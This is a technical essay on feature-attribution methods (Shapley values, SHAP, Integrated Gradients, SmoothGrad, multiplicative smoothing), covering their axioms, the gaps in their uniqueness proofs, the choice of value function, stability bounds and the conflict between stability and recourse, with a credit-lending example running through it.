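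Young's theorem is useful to somebody who doubts linearity, because it reaches the same scores without assuming it.

### The symmetry axiom that SHAP left out

Lundberg and Lee based their argument for SHAP on Young's theorem. They required completeness, monotonicity (which they called "consistency") and missingness, which means that a feature absent from the input gets a score of 0. They left out symmetry because they believed monotonicity implied it.

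Adding up correctly and being monotonic are not enough to single out the Shapley value. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a counterexample that fixes one ordering of the features and gives each feature its marginal contribution in that ordering. If debt always comes first, the toy risk score gets the attribution (0, 1). The scores add up correctly, and since each score is a single marginal contribution, it cannot fall when all of that feature's marginal contributions rise or stay the same. The rule also satisfies linearity and the dummy property. But it violates symmetry, because it treats debt and missed payments differently only on the basis of their order.

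The mistake is in a step that swaps two features. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, points out that this step already needs symmetry. But adding symmetry for all features would contradict missingness. Suppose v(S) is the number of features in S, and the second feature is absent from the input. Missingness gives the second feature 0, so symmetry would give the first feature 0 too, but completeness requires the first to get 1. Van Batenburg therefore proves a theorem that applies symmetry and monotonicity only to the features that are present.

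None of this changes the SHAP values, but it does change which axioms a user must accept to derive them. Sarpong and Commey, for example, still repeat the theorem with the shorter list of axioms, which omits symmetry.

### What Integrated Gradients assumes

Sundararajan and colleagues began with two requirements that many existing methods fail. The first is sensitivity. If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. Gradients fail this on f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises by 1, but the gradient at the input is 0.

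Their second requirement is implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same attributions. Deep SHAP, which combines Shapley values layer by layer, fails this requirement. Sundararajan and Najmi show this with the product x₁·x₂·x₃, using input (1, 1, 1) and baseline (0, 0, 0). Deep SHAP gives attributions of (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) if the network multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, and (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) if it multiplies x₂ and x₃ first.

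The other axioms are completeness, linearity, the dummy property and symmetry, but the last two now refer to the model f instead of a value function. A dummy is a variable that f does not depend on. Symmetry requires equal scores for two variables if swapping them never changes the output of f and they have the same value in the input and the same value in the baseline.

Integrated Gradients satisfies all of these, with a qualification for completeness. The original proof assumed only that f is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, which Lerma and Lucas (2021) point out is too weak in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*. Cantor's staircase function meets this assumption and rises from 0 to 1, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the derivative gives 0. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for functions with a limit on how steeply they can rise,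 provided that f is differentiable at almost every point of the line from baseline to input. The second condition can fail even for a tiny network that computes max(x₁, x₂). This function has no partial derivatives anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so Integrated Gradients is undefined for that baseline and input.

### The link to the Aumann–Shapley value

Integrated Gradients is a kind of Shapley value, known in economics as the Aumann–Shapley method. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley developed it for games with a continuum of tiny players. Sundararajan and Najmi explain the connection by cutting each feature into m equal slices, treating each slice as a player, and adding up the Shapley values of each feature's slices.

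We can do this exactly for the toy score x₁·x₂². A slice of debt adds (1/m)·(k/m)², where k is the number of missed-payment slices that came before it. In a random ordering, k is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to m. Averaging over k and adding up the m slices gives debt a score of

1/3 + 1/(6m).

With one slice per feature this is 1/2, the ordinary Shapley value. It is 5/12 with two slices and 0.35 with ten, and it approaches 1/3, the Integrated Gradients score, as the number of slices grows. When the slices are thin, a typical ordering adds debt and missed payments at nearly the same rate, so it stays close to the straight line along which Integrated Gradients integrates the derivatives.

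### The gap in the first uniqueness proof

A path method moves from the baseline to the input along some path and adds up each partial derivative on the way. Sundararajan and colleagues argued in two steps that Integrated Gradients, which follows a straight line, is special, but both steps turned out to have gaps. First, citing a theorem by Eric Friedman, they said that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, the dummy property, linearity and completeness. Second, they said that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

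Friedman's theorem is about dividing a cost among people who demand a service. It assumes that costs never fall when somebody demands more and that nobody receives a negative share. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that the theorem does not apply to neural networks, whose outputs can fall. If negative scores are allowed, the axioms also permit paths that double back.

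Such a path can give absurd results. For the toy score, one such path starts at (0, 0), goes round the square through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then goes through (1, 0) to (1, 1). Debt falls from 1 to 0 while missed payments are at 1, which contributes −1 to debt's attribution. Every other change in debt happens while missed payments are at 0 and contributes nothing. The attributions are (−1, 2), which sum to 1, and the method satisfies all four axioms. Yet debt gets a negative attribution even though more debt never lowers the risk in this model.

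Lundstrom and colleagues ruled this out with an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no feature get a negative score if f never decreases along any path that moves each feature from its baseline value to its input value without doubling back. They proved that, for smooth models, the methods satisfying completeness, linearity, the dummy property and this new axiom are exactly the averages of path methods that use such paths. The proof adds a linear function to f that is steep enough to make the sum non-decreasing, applies Friedman's theorem to the sum, and then subtracts the linear part. The result extends to ReLU networks as long as the paths do not run along the kinks.

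This test allows averages over paths, so the single-reference Shapley value passes it just as Integrated Gradients does. The Shapley value averages over d! paths along the edges of the box between baseline and input, each changing one feature at a time. Sundararajan and colleagues knew that allowing averages would include the Shapley value, and claimed uniqueness only among methods that use a single path.

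The second step fails because symmetry restricts the path only when the two features have equal baseline values and equal input values. Lerma and Lucas constructed a path that is straight in those cases and curved in others. For f = x₁·x₂, baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1/2), Integrated Gradients gives each feature 1/4, while their path gives 11/48 and 13/48. They call the example artificial and see no reason to abandon straight lines because of it. But curved paths also have practical uses. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) adapts its path to the model to reduce noise, and includes a proof that the method preserves symmetry.

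### Four repaired theorems

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) adds affine scale invariance to close the second gap. Under this axiom, the scores stay the same when a feature's units or zero point change, as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and the model is adjusted to match. If a baseline and input differ in every feature, rescaling can turn them into (0, …, 0) and (1, …, 1). Symmetry forces the path between those two points onto the diagonal, and the path stays straight when the rescaling is undone.

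They also proved three results that do not assume a path method at the outset:

| Methods considered | Conditions that leave only Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|
| Single paths that never double back | Symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| Any method with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
| Any method with a baseline, smooth models | Completeness, linearity, dummy property, symmetric monotonicity |
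| Any method with a baseline, smooth models | The exponent rule, continuity under Taylor approximation |

Proportionality requires the scores to be proportional to the feature values when f depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. Symmetric monotonicity requires that if f never rises faster in feature i than g does in feature j, then i's score per unit of change under f must not exceed j's under g. The exponent rule divides a product of powers in proportion to the exponents, and continuity extends this division from polynomials to the functions they approximate. For ReLU networks, the third result requires either non-decreasing positivity or a version of symmetric monotonicity that doesn't use derivatives.

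The second row repairs a similar claim by Sundararajan and Najmi, whose proof also relied on results for non-negative cost shares.

### Why two unique methods disagree

On x₁·x₂², the Shapley value gives (1/2, 1/2) and Integrated Gradients gives (1/3, 2/3), although each method has a uniqueness theorem. The theorems are compatible because they apply symmetry to different things. Shapley's theorem uses only the values of f at the four corners, where debt and missed payments are interchangeable, so the two must receive equal attributions. Integrated Gradients uses the function itself, where they are not interchangeable because f(1, 1/2) is 1/4 and f(1/2, 1) is 1/2. Its symmetry axiom therefore does not apply, and the theorem's other conditions determine the attributions.

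The exponent rule is the clearest example of what those conditions assume. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider a product in which one feature has the exponent 100 and the other the exponent 1, with both features 2 above the baseline. The Shapley value splits the increase equally between the features, which they call naive, while Integrated Gradients gives 100/101 of it to the first. The two methods differ on exactly whether a squared feature deserves twice the credit, so a theorem that assumes the exponent rule can hardly settle that question, even though many readers will agree with Lundstrom and Razaviyayn.

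Two other axioms are more useful for comparing the methods, because a user can judge them before picking a method. Under demand monotonicity, if f never falls when a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its score. Integrated Gradients violates this on the earlier example f = min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0). At (1, 3) it gives x₁ the whole output of 1, but at (4, 3) it gives x₁ nothing, because x₂ is now smaller. Between the same points, the Shapley value for x₁ rises from 1/2 to 3/2.

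Integrated Gradients satisfies the proportionality axiom, which the Shapley value can violate. For the cube of x₁ + x₂ with input (5, 1), Sundararajan and Najmi report Integrated Gradients scores of 180 and 36, in the same 5 to 1 ratio as the features, while the Shapley value gives 170 and 46. If the features are two investors' contributions to one fund, 5 to 1 looks like the right split. The axiom is less useful to a lender, because adding an applicant's debt to her missed payments makes little sense. Both methods satisfy linearity, dummy property, symmetry and affine scale invariance. Sundararajan and Najmi add demand monotonicity to these axioms to characterise the Shapley value, and proportionality to characterise Integrated Gradients.

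### The axioms hold for a value function that somebody chose

Shapley's theorem takes v as given, and two people who accept every axiom can still disagree about v. Suppose again that two columns are always equal in the data and that the model is f = x₁. This time both columns have mean 0, and the applicant has the value 1 in each. The table compares the interventional rule with the conditional (also called observational) rule.

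| What is known | v, interventional | v, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | (1, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) |

The only difference is in the third row, where knowing x₂ reveals x₁. The conditional rule therefore assigns half the output to x₂, although the model does not use it. This does not violate the dummy property, because x₂ is a dummy in f but not in the conditional game. The claim that SHAP gives irrelevant features a score of zero is therefore ambiguous, because "irrelevant" can mean being a dummy in f or in the conditional game.

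### The case for the interventional rule

Sundararajan and Najmi object strongly to crediting features that the model does not use. If a lender's model ignores a protected characteristic, as an auditor requires, conditional scores could still make it look as if the model used that characteristic. In their experiment, a linear model of diabetes progression ignored seven of its ten features, but the conditional scores for all seven were non-zero.

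They also show that a feature's conditional score can fall even when increasing the feature raises the model's output. Take the model f = 100x₁ + x₂ and three equally common cases, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The output always rises with x₂, but when x₁ = 1, the conditional score of x₂ falls from about 16 at x₂ = 0 to about −8 at x₂ = 1. In this data, x₂ = 0 guarantees that x₁ = 1, and x₂ gets credit for that information.

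Another objection concerns sparse data. If conditional averages are computed directly from the training rows and every value in the applicant's row is unique, knowing any one feature identifies the row. Every non-empty set of features then has the value f(x), so all the features get the same score, whatever the model does. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would be enough to cause this. Averaging over nearby rows helps, but the scores then depend on which rows count as nearby. This is a serious practical problem, but it is an objection to one way of estimating conditional averages, not to the rule itself.

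Their claim that the conditional rule violates linearity is weaker, because their example changes which features count as players. In that example, x₂ gets 22.5 from the model x₂², where only x₂ is a player, nothing from the model x₁, where only x₁ is a player, and 13.25 from the sum of the two models, where both are players. If both features are players throughout, x₂ gets 11.25 from the first model and 2 from the second, which add up to 13.25.

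Dominik Janzing, Lenon Minorics and Patrick Blöbaum (2020) gave a causal argument for the same side in *Feature Relevance Quantification in Explainable AI*. Attribution should explain how the model turns its inputs into an output, and the inputs are the only causes in that process. Setting one input to a new value does not change the others, even if the quantities they record are correlated in the world. In the example with equal columns, overwriting x₂ in the file does not change the prediction, so the score of 0 is right.

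The interventional rule still requires a choice of baseline distribution. Suppose f = x₁·x₂, half the population is at (0, 0), half is at (1, 1), and the input to explain is (1, 1). If the program draws whole rows from the population, each feature gets an attribution of 1/4. If it draws each column separately, as though the columns were independent, the average baseline output drops from 1/2 to 1/4 and each feature gets 3/8.

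### The case for the conditional rule

The interventional rule requires running the model on combinations that may never occur, such as x₁ = 1 with x₂ = 0 when the two columns are always equal. *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Christopher Frye, Damien de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) argues that an explanation should not depend on the model's behavior on such inputs, because nothing in training determines that behavior.

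When the two columns are equal, the models x₁, x₂ and 6x₁ − 5x₂ make the same prediction for everybody in the data. Their interventional scores are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (6, −5), respectively, while their conditional scores are all (1/2, 1/2). Somebody who wants to know what predicts risk in this population doesn't need the difference between (1, 0) and (6, −5), which reflects an accident of training. But the difference could matter to a lender, because if a clerk mistypes x₂ as 0, the third model's output jumps from 1 to 6, and the conditional scores don't reflect that sensitivity.

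Hugh Chen, Joseph Janizek and colleagues (2020) concluded in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right rule depends on the purpose. Interventional scores suit someone who wants to know what the model does with its inputs, and conditional scores suit someone who uses the model to learn about the population. I find this persuasive, provided whoever reports a score also reports the rule. On this view, the lender's adverse action notice calls for the interventional rule. An auditor looking for columns that stand in for a protected characteristic may prefer the conditional rule because it credits columns the model does not read.

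### What a user gains from each axiom

The dummy property is the easiest to defend. With a single reference input or the interventional rule, it guarantees that a feature the model ignores will not appear among the principal reasons. But a feature the model uses can also score zero, for instance if its value equals the baseline value.

Symmetry prevents arbitrary choices, such as the order of the columns, from affecting the scores. It does not guarantee equal scores for two features that the model treats alike and that have the same value, though many users expect this. For f = x₁ + x₂ and an applicant at (2, 2), with population averages of 1.1 and 1.9, the scores are 0.9 and 0.1. They differ because the scores compare the applicant with the population, and the first value is much further above its average.

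Monotonicity is useful for comparing versions of a model. If a lender updates its model so that missed payments contribute at least as much as before to every combination of the other features, the Shapley value for missed payments cannot fall. But to rely on this guarantee, the lender would have to check every combination, and with 20 features there are more than half a million for each feature.

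Completeness and linearity are harder to justify. In *Problems with Shapley-Value-Based Explanations as Feature Importance Measures* (2020), Elizabeth Kumar, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and colleagues object that neither has an evident explanatory purpose. Shares of a payoff have to add up to the payoff, but it is less clear why somebody who wants to understand a prediction needs attributions that add up to it.

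Sundararajan and colleagues defend completeness for outputs that people use as numbers, such as an insurance premium. Completeness lets a customer see how much of the difference between her premium and the reference premium each feature accounts for. They concede that completeness matters less when the model only picks a label.

Giving up completeness can make attributions easier to interpret. The Banzhaf value, also from game theory, averages a feature's marginal contributions over all sets of the other features with equal weight. It satisfies symmetry, linearity, the dummy property and monotonicity, but not completeness. Under the earlier rule that requires all three warning signs, it gives each sign 1/4, which means that if every combination of the other two signs is equally likely, adding the remaining one triggers the flag a quarter of the time. The Shapley value gives each sign 1/3.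 These values add up to 1, but their meaning is less direct, because 1/3 is the probability that a sign comes last in a random ordering. Someone who doesn't need the attributions to add up to the total may well prefer the Banzhaf value.

Linearity is useful in practice. A random forest's prediction is the average of its trees' predictions, so a program can compute attributions for each tree and average them. Sundararajan and Najmi add that an attribution forces a linear description on the model, so it should at least preserve any linear structure the model already has. These are good reasons to want linearity for sums and averages of models, but many steps between a model and a decision are not linear. Suppose a lender computes the score 2x₁ + x₂, refuses anyone who scores 2.5 or more, and compares an applicant at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0). The Shapley values are (2, 1) for the score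 and (1/2, 1/2) for the refusal, because neither feature alone reaches the threshold. The first feature is the principal reason for her score, but the two features tie as reasons for the refusal, and linearity gives no way to derive one set of values from the other.

Young's theorem partly answers the objection because it derives the Shapley value from monotonicity without assuming linearity. But it still assumes completeness, which Bilodeau and colleagues argue is poorly suited to the questions people usually ask. For example, an applicant might ask whether paying off some debt would lower her predicted risk. Her question is about a change near her present situation, but the scores must add up to the whole difference between her prediction and the baseline prediction, so they may not answer it.

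## Whether an explanation can be made stable under small changes of the input

An applicant who wants to plan around an explanation needs it to stay the same when her file changes slightly. If one extra dollar of debt could replace her principal reason with a different one, neither reason would be much use to her.

The Lipschitz condition mentioned earlier puts a number on this. In symbols, an attribution method has Lipschitz constant K on a model if

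‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − y‖

for all inputs x and y, where ‖·‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length. The model has a constant of its own, L, for which |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖. A small L means that predictions change slowly, but it does not guarantee that a finite K exists.

### Steady predictions and jumping gradients

Suppose a risk score is the larger of two warning signs, f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂), so that L = 1. Two applicants are almost identical, and the baseline is (0, 0):

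| Applicant | Prediction | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Shapley value, single-reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.51, 0.50) | 0.51 | (1, 0) | (0.51, 0) | (0.26, 0.25) |
| (0.50, 0.51) | 0.51 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.51) | (0.25, 0.26) |

The gradient has no finite K here, because swapping the two signs changes it by the same amount however close the applicants are to the line x₁ = x₂. The swap also makes Integrated Gradients move all the credit from one sign to the other, but it changes each Shapley value by only 0.01.

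The gradient's jump accurately reflects the model, since a tiny increase in the first sign raises the first applicant's score and leaves the second's unchanged. Stability and accuracy about the model can therefore conflict. The top feature also changes in every column. A finite K limits how much the scores change, but their order can still change, so the lender still needs a minimum difference below which it reports a tie.

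Smooth models can have the same problem if they curve sharply. In the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.02·sin(100x₂), the sine term never changes the output by more than 0.02, but its slope ranges from −2 to 2. At (0.5, 0), the output is 0.5 and the gradient is (1, 2). Adding about 0.0157 to x₂ raises the output by 0.02, and subtracting 0.02 from x₁ returns it to exactly 0.5. The gradient at this new point is (1, 0), so the second feature has gone from the top score to zero.

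An attacker can do this deliberately, and an image has thousands of pixels to adjust instead of two features. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2019) that small changes to an image can substantially alter its attribution without changing the prediction. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues demonstrated the same weakness in *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame* (2019) and attributed it to the curvature of the model.

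Later research focused on making gradients smoother. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, list the main remedies: averaging gradients over random noise, replacing ReLU with smoother functions, penalising second derivatives, and weight decay (a training penalty on large weights).

### From a smooth model to a stable attribution

The stability of gradient attribution depends on the model's curvature. If the gradient of f has Lipschitz constant β, then gradient attribution has K = β by definition. The rippled function has an L of about 2.2 but a β of 200.

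For Integrated Gradients, a short calculation gives K ≤ L + βR/2, where R is the largest difference between a feature and its baseline value. Each score is a feature's difference from the baseline multiplied by its average derivative along the line from the baseline to the input. L bounds the effect of changes in the difference, and βR/2 bounds the effect of changes in the average derivative. The factor 1/2 appears because points on that line move half as far as the input on average.

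Lin and colleagues prove that methods that work by removing features do not need β at all. For the Shapley value under the single-reference or interventional rule, the proof takes three steps:

1. Move the input by a distance D. For every set S, the features that v(S) keeps move by at most D, so v(S) changes by at most L·D. Averaging over a baseline distribution cannot increase this.
2. A marginal contribution is the difference between two values of v, so it changes by at most 2·L·D. A Shapley value is an average of marginal contributions, so the same limit applies to it.
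3. With d scores, each changing by at most 2·L·D, the whole vector changes by at most 2√d·L·D.

So K ≤ 2√d·L. The same bound holds for the Banzhaf value and leave-one-out, which scores a feature by how much the output changes when only that feature is missing. For the two applicants in the table, the bound limits the change to 0.04, and the Shapley values change by 0.014.

The bound is much less informative for images. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Changing each by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, moves the photograph a distance of about 1.5. With L = 1 and every value treated as a separate feature, the bound allows the attribution to change by about 1,180, although the model's output may range only from 0 to 1. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are often too conservative, because L describes the steepest part of the model and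 an explanation usually concerns a much flatter part.

Their intermediate results imply a much better bound for the Banzhaf value. They show that if the vector of all 2^d values v(S) changes by some length, the Banzhaf scores change by at most 2/2^(d/2) times that length. If no single v(S) changes by more than L·D, the whole vector changes by at most 2^(d/2)·L·D. The powers of 2 cancel, so K ≤ 2L for any number of features. The photograph's attribution could then change by at most 3, instead of 1,180. The corresponding factor for the Shapley value is √(2/d), which does not cancel the 2^(d/2). They also prove that the Shapley value has the smallest such factor of any method that satisfies completeness and keeps each score between the feature's smallest and largest marginal contributions. Choosing the Banzhaf value for its better bound therefore means giving up completeness.

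### The choice of value function

With the conditional rule, a change in one feature also changes what the model expects of the features it cannot see. Lin and colleagues therefore replace L with L + 2BM. B is the largest absolute output of the model, and M limits how fast the distribution of the unseen features changes with the known ones. M is zero when the features are independent. For two standardised, normally distributed features with correlation ρ, their formula becomes

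M = ½·√(2ρ/(1 − ρ²)).

With L = B = 1, the factor L + 2BM is about 2.2 at a correlation of 0.5 and about 11 at 0.99. When two columns are nearly copies of each other, the conditional rule has almost no guarantee of input stability.

The conditional rule is safer when somebody changes the model instead of the input. In 2020, Slack and colleagues built models that hide their reliance on a sensitive feature from LIME and SHAP. Such a model can behave one way on realistic inputs and another way on the artificial combinations that these methods create. Lin and colleagues prove that the Shapley values of two models differ by at most 2√d times the largest difference between their outputs. Under the conditional rule, this difference is measured only on realistic inputs. This is why x₁ and 6x₁ − 5x₂ had the same conditional scores in the earlier example with two equal columns.

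Since K depends on L, training a model with a smaller L can make its attributions more stable. For a neural network, L is at most the product of the layers' spectral norms, and weight decay keeps those norms down. Lin and colleagues trained networks with increasing weight decay on wine-quality data and on handwritten digits. With more weight decay, the networks' Shapley values changed less when the inputs changed, and on the wine data this held for all three value functions. This method changes the model itself, so it can't help a lender explain decisions its current model has already made.

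### What averaging over noise buys

SmoothGrad leaves the model alone. If its noise is normal with standard deviation σ in each feature, the average gradient to which it converges has

K ≤ √(2/π) · L/σ ≈ 0.8·L/σ.

This is because the noise distributions around two nearby inputs largely overlap, so most of the gradients in their averages are the same. Only the parts that don't overlap can make the averages differ, and their share grows in proportion to the distance between the inputs divided by σ. The bound does not involve β, so it holds even for models with kinks.

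With σ = 0.1, SmoothGrad gives the two applicants in the table scores of (0.53, 0.47) and (0.47, 0.53), whereas the plain gradient gave (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the other example, noise of 0.03 is enough to remove almost all of the ripple, and the second feature's score stays between about −0.02 and 0.02.

Smoothing makes the scores more stable, but they no longer describe the model at the input itself. Suppose a model's risk score rises from 0 to 0.5 on a very steep ramp at a debt of 0.5 and is flat everywhere else. If an applicant with a debt of 0.4 borrows slightly more, her risk score doesn't change, so the gradient is correctly 0. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 gives debt an attribution score of about 1.2. She may welcome the warning that a threshold is near, but she would be wrong to conclude that one more dollar of debt raises her predicted risk. A larger σ gives a stronger stability guarantee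 but averages the gradient over a wider area.

The bound also applies only to the exact average. If a program reuses 50 fixed noise vectors, the score for f(x) = |x| moves in steps of 0.04 as x passes zero, because each vector contributes either −1 or 1.

### A different guarantee called stability

Some papers call an explanation "stable" if it lists the most important features and the model's prediction stays the same when more features are added to that list. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, give an example in which the quarter of an image with the highest SHAP scores is enough for a classifier to recognise a goldfish, but adding one more patch of the image changes the prediction to "axolotl".

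An explanation can be written as a mask α, with a 1 for each selected feature and a 0 for every other feature, and x⊙α is the input x with the unselected features set to zero. Xue and colleagues call the explanation stable if the model predicts the same class for x⊙α and x⊙α′ for every mask α′ that contains α. This definition compares predictions on masked copies of a single input, so it does not limit how much the scores change when the input changes. An explanation that selects every feature is always stable.

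With 16 of 64 patches selected, there are 2⁴⁸ masks to check, or about 280 trillion, so Xue and colleagues use two weaker properties. Incremental stability with radius r allows adding up to r features to the selected ones. Decremental stability with radius r allows removing up to r unselected features from the full input.

Their method, multiplicative smoothing, replaces the original model h with an average over random masks. Each mask keeps each feature with probability λ:

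f(x) = E[h(x⊙s)], with P(sᵢ = 1) = λ.

Adding one feature to the selection can affect h only when the random mask keeps that feature. This happens with probability λ, and the outputs of h lie between 0 and 1, so each class probability of f changes by at most λ. Adding r features changes it by at most rλ. In the worst case, the leading class loses rλ and the runner-up gains rλ, so the guaranteed radius is

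r = (p₁ − p₂)/(2λ),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest class probabilities for the selected features. The same formula gives the decremental radius if p₁ and p₂ come from the full input.

With p₁ = 0.8, p₂ = 0.1 and λ = 1/4, the formula gives 1.4, so adding any one patch is guaranteed not to change the prediction. If the probabilities stayed the same at λ = 1/8, the guarantee would cover two added patches. Even for a completely certain model, the formula gives at most 1/(2λ), which is four patches out of 64 at λ = 1/8. There is no guarantee when λ is above 1/2.

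If each feature had an independent random draw, computing f exactly would take 2ⁿ runs of h for n features. The proof doesn't require independence, so Xue and colleagues let all features share one random number. Each feature has a fixed offset, and the mask keeps the feature if its offset plus the shared number, wrapped around at 1, is at most λ. Only q different masks are possible, and q = 64 was enough in their experiments. The smoothed model is therefore deterministic and can be computed exactly with 64 runs of h.

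However, the offsets can affect the result. With λ = 1/2, two features whose offsets differ by 1/2 never appear in the same mask, so a model that needs both would never receive them together, although the guarantee would still hold. Xue and colleagues mention unlucky offsets as a possible drawback but did not encounter any.

They tested the method on two image classifiers, Vision Transformer and ResNet50, and on RoBERTa, a language model that classified the sentiment of tweets. They computed the certificates on 2,000 inputs from each data set. Decremental radii were larger than incremental ones, as expected, because a model is more confident when most of the image is visible. The guarantees were also very conservative, covering changes to a few patches at most. In a search for harmful additions on 250 images, the prediction often survived changes to as much as half of the image.

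A smaller λ extends the guarantee but hides more of the input. Accuracy fell as λ decreased, most sharply for ResNet50. Xue and colleagues suspect that transformers cope better with random masking. The guarantee applies only to f, so it does not protect a user who keeps making decisions with h.

### Estimating how often the prediction survives

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, avoid this problem by measuring how often the prediction stays the same instead of requiring that it always does. They define the stability rate τᵣ as the probability that the prediction stays the same under a mask chosen uniformly from all masks that add at most r features to the selection. They call this soft stability, and the earlier, stricter requirement hard stability.

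Their algorithm draws N such masks, runs the original model on each, and reports the fraction that keep the prediction. By Hoeffding's inequality, this fraction is within ε of τᵣ with probability at least 1 − δ if

N ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

For ε = δ = 0.1, this comes to 150 masks, regardless of the model or the number of features. If all 150 leave the prediction unchanged, then with 90% confidence, at most about 1.5% of the allowed masks change it.

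Jin and colleagues describe this last result as certifying hard stability, but it still permits exceptions. In their image experiments, the explanation contains 49 of 196 patches, which leaves 147 to add. At radius 1 there are 148 masks, including the one that adds nothing. If exactly one of the 147 patches changes the prediction when added, 150 random draws miss its mask 36% of the time. Running the model on all 148 masks would find it for certain, with slightly less computation. Sampling is worthwhile only at larger radii, where there are too many masks to check them all.

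The stability rate at a large radius mostly measures the effect of large additions, not small ones. There are far more ways to add 73 patches than to add 5, so at a radius of 100, most of the masks add around 73 of the 147. An explanation might fail whenever five patches are added and still have a high rate at radius 100, because most of the masks at that radius reveal so much of the image.

Jin and colleagues applied the method to 2,000 images and 10,653 tweets. On images, explanations from LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than those from gradient-based methods, and all of them did better than randomly selected patches. The differences were less clear for RoBERTa. Multiplicative smoothing distinguished the explanation methods much less well, because its guarantees held only up to small radii.

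They also found that mild smoothing, with λ of at least 1/2, generally raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy. The improvement was clearest for the ResNet models. To explain it, they write the model's output as a sum of unanimity games, which Shapley's proof also uses. Smoothing multiplies the weight of each set T by λ^|T|, so it weakens interactions among many features the most.

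Their stability bound contains an error. It counts only sets containing just added features and omits sets that combine added and selected ones. Suppose a model outputs 1 when two features are both present and 0 otherwise, and an explanation selects only the first. The printed bound implies perfect stability, but adding the second feature changes the output from 0 to 1. The argument still works when the missing sets are included, because each contains at least one added feature, so smoothing multiplies its contribution by λ or less. But the theorem also assumes that smoothing doesn't change the output's distance from the decision boundary. If a model outputs 1 when a single selected feature is present and the boundary is at 0.5, smoothing with λ = 0.6 reduces the output to 0.6 and its distance from the boundary from 0.5 to 0.1. The experiments are better evidence for mild smoothing than the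 theorem is.

Jin and colleagues note that their guarantee is statistical and does not protect against an adversary, who would search for the rare harmful addition rather than choose an addition at random.

### Why stable scores cannot always point to an improvement

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that, for some models, no attribution can both change gradually with the input and tell people how to get a better decision. They call an attribution recourse sensitive if, whenever a person can reach a good enough outcome, the scores point towards one that she can reach. The length of the score vector does not matter, and if no such outcome is within reach, the scores can be anything.

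One of their examples is a website that accepts a profile photo only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. Let x be the person's brightness minus the background's, scaled so that the site accepts the photo when |x| ≥ 1. The user can change x by at most 1.1. Since x is the only feature, the attribution is a single number φ(x), and its sign indicates whether the user should increase or decrease x.

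1. At x = 0.5, she can reach 1 by moving 0.5 to the right. Reaching −1 would take a move of 1.5, which is too far. So φ(0.5) must be positive.
2. At x = −0.5, only −1 is within reach, so φ(−0.5) must be negative.
3. If φ is continuous, the intermediate value theorem gives a point c between −0.5 and 0.5 where φ(c) = 0.
4. At c, the nearer of 1 and −1 is at most 1 away, so she can still get the photo accepted. But a score of 0 points in no direction, so φ is not recourse sensitive at c.

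A function with a finite Lipschitz constant is continuous, so no choice of K avoids the problem. But the problem depends on how far she can change x. If she could change it by only 0.9, nobody between −0.1 and 0.1 could get a photo accepted, and φ(x) = x would satisfy both requirements.

The full theorem covers any positive limit on movement and many definitions of a good enough outcome, such as raising a credit score by a set amount. For each combination of limit and definition, the two requirements are incompatible for some continuous model, though not necessarily every model. A function as simple as x² can make them incompatible.

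Agarwal and colleagues had already proved that SmoothGrad and C-LIME have finite Lipschitz constants, so the theorem implies that both sometimes fail to show an available improvement. For x², SmoothGrad gives 2x. This is 0 at x = 0, even though moving in either direction would raise the output. Fokkema and colleagues found the same failure in a rejected photo with low contrast. Gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and LIME with its default patches gave every pixel a score of 0. SHAP gave every pixel a tiny negative score, and LIME with the person and the background as its two patches gave every pixel a large positive score. Making the whole photo lighter or darker does not improve its contrast, so none of these explanations would have helped the user.

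### Ways around the conflict

Fokkema and colleagues think recourse should come before stability if recourse is the purpose of the explanation. A counterfactual explanation, which reports the smallest change that would lead to acceptance, is always recourse sensitive. In the photo example, it gives +0.99 at x = 0.01 and −0.99 at x = −0.01. For a model that only accepts or rejects, with no restriction on which features the user may change, the points where the nearest accepted input is not unique have measure zero. They still matter, because everybody near such a point has a close neighbour who gets very different advice.

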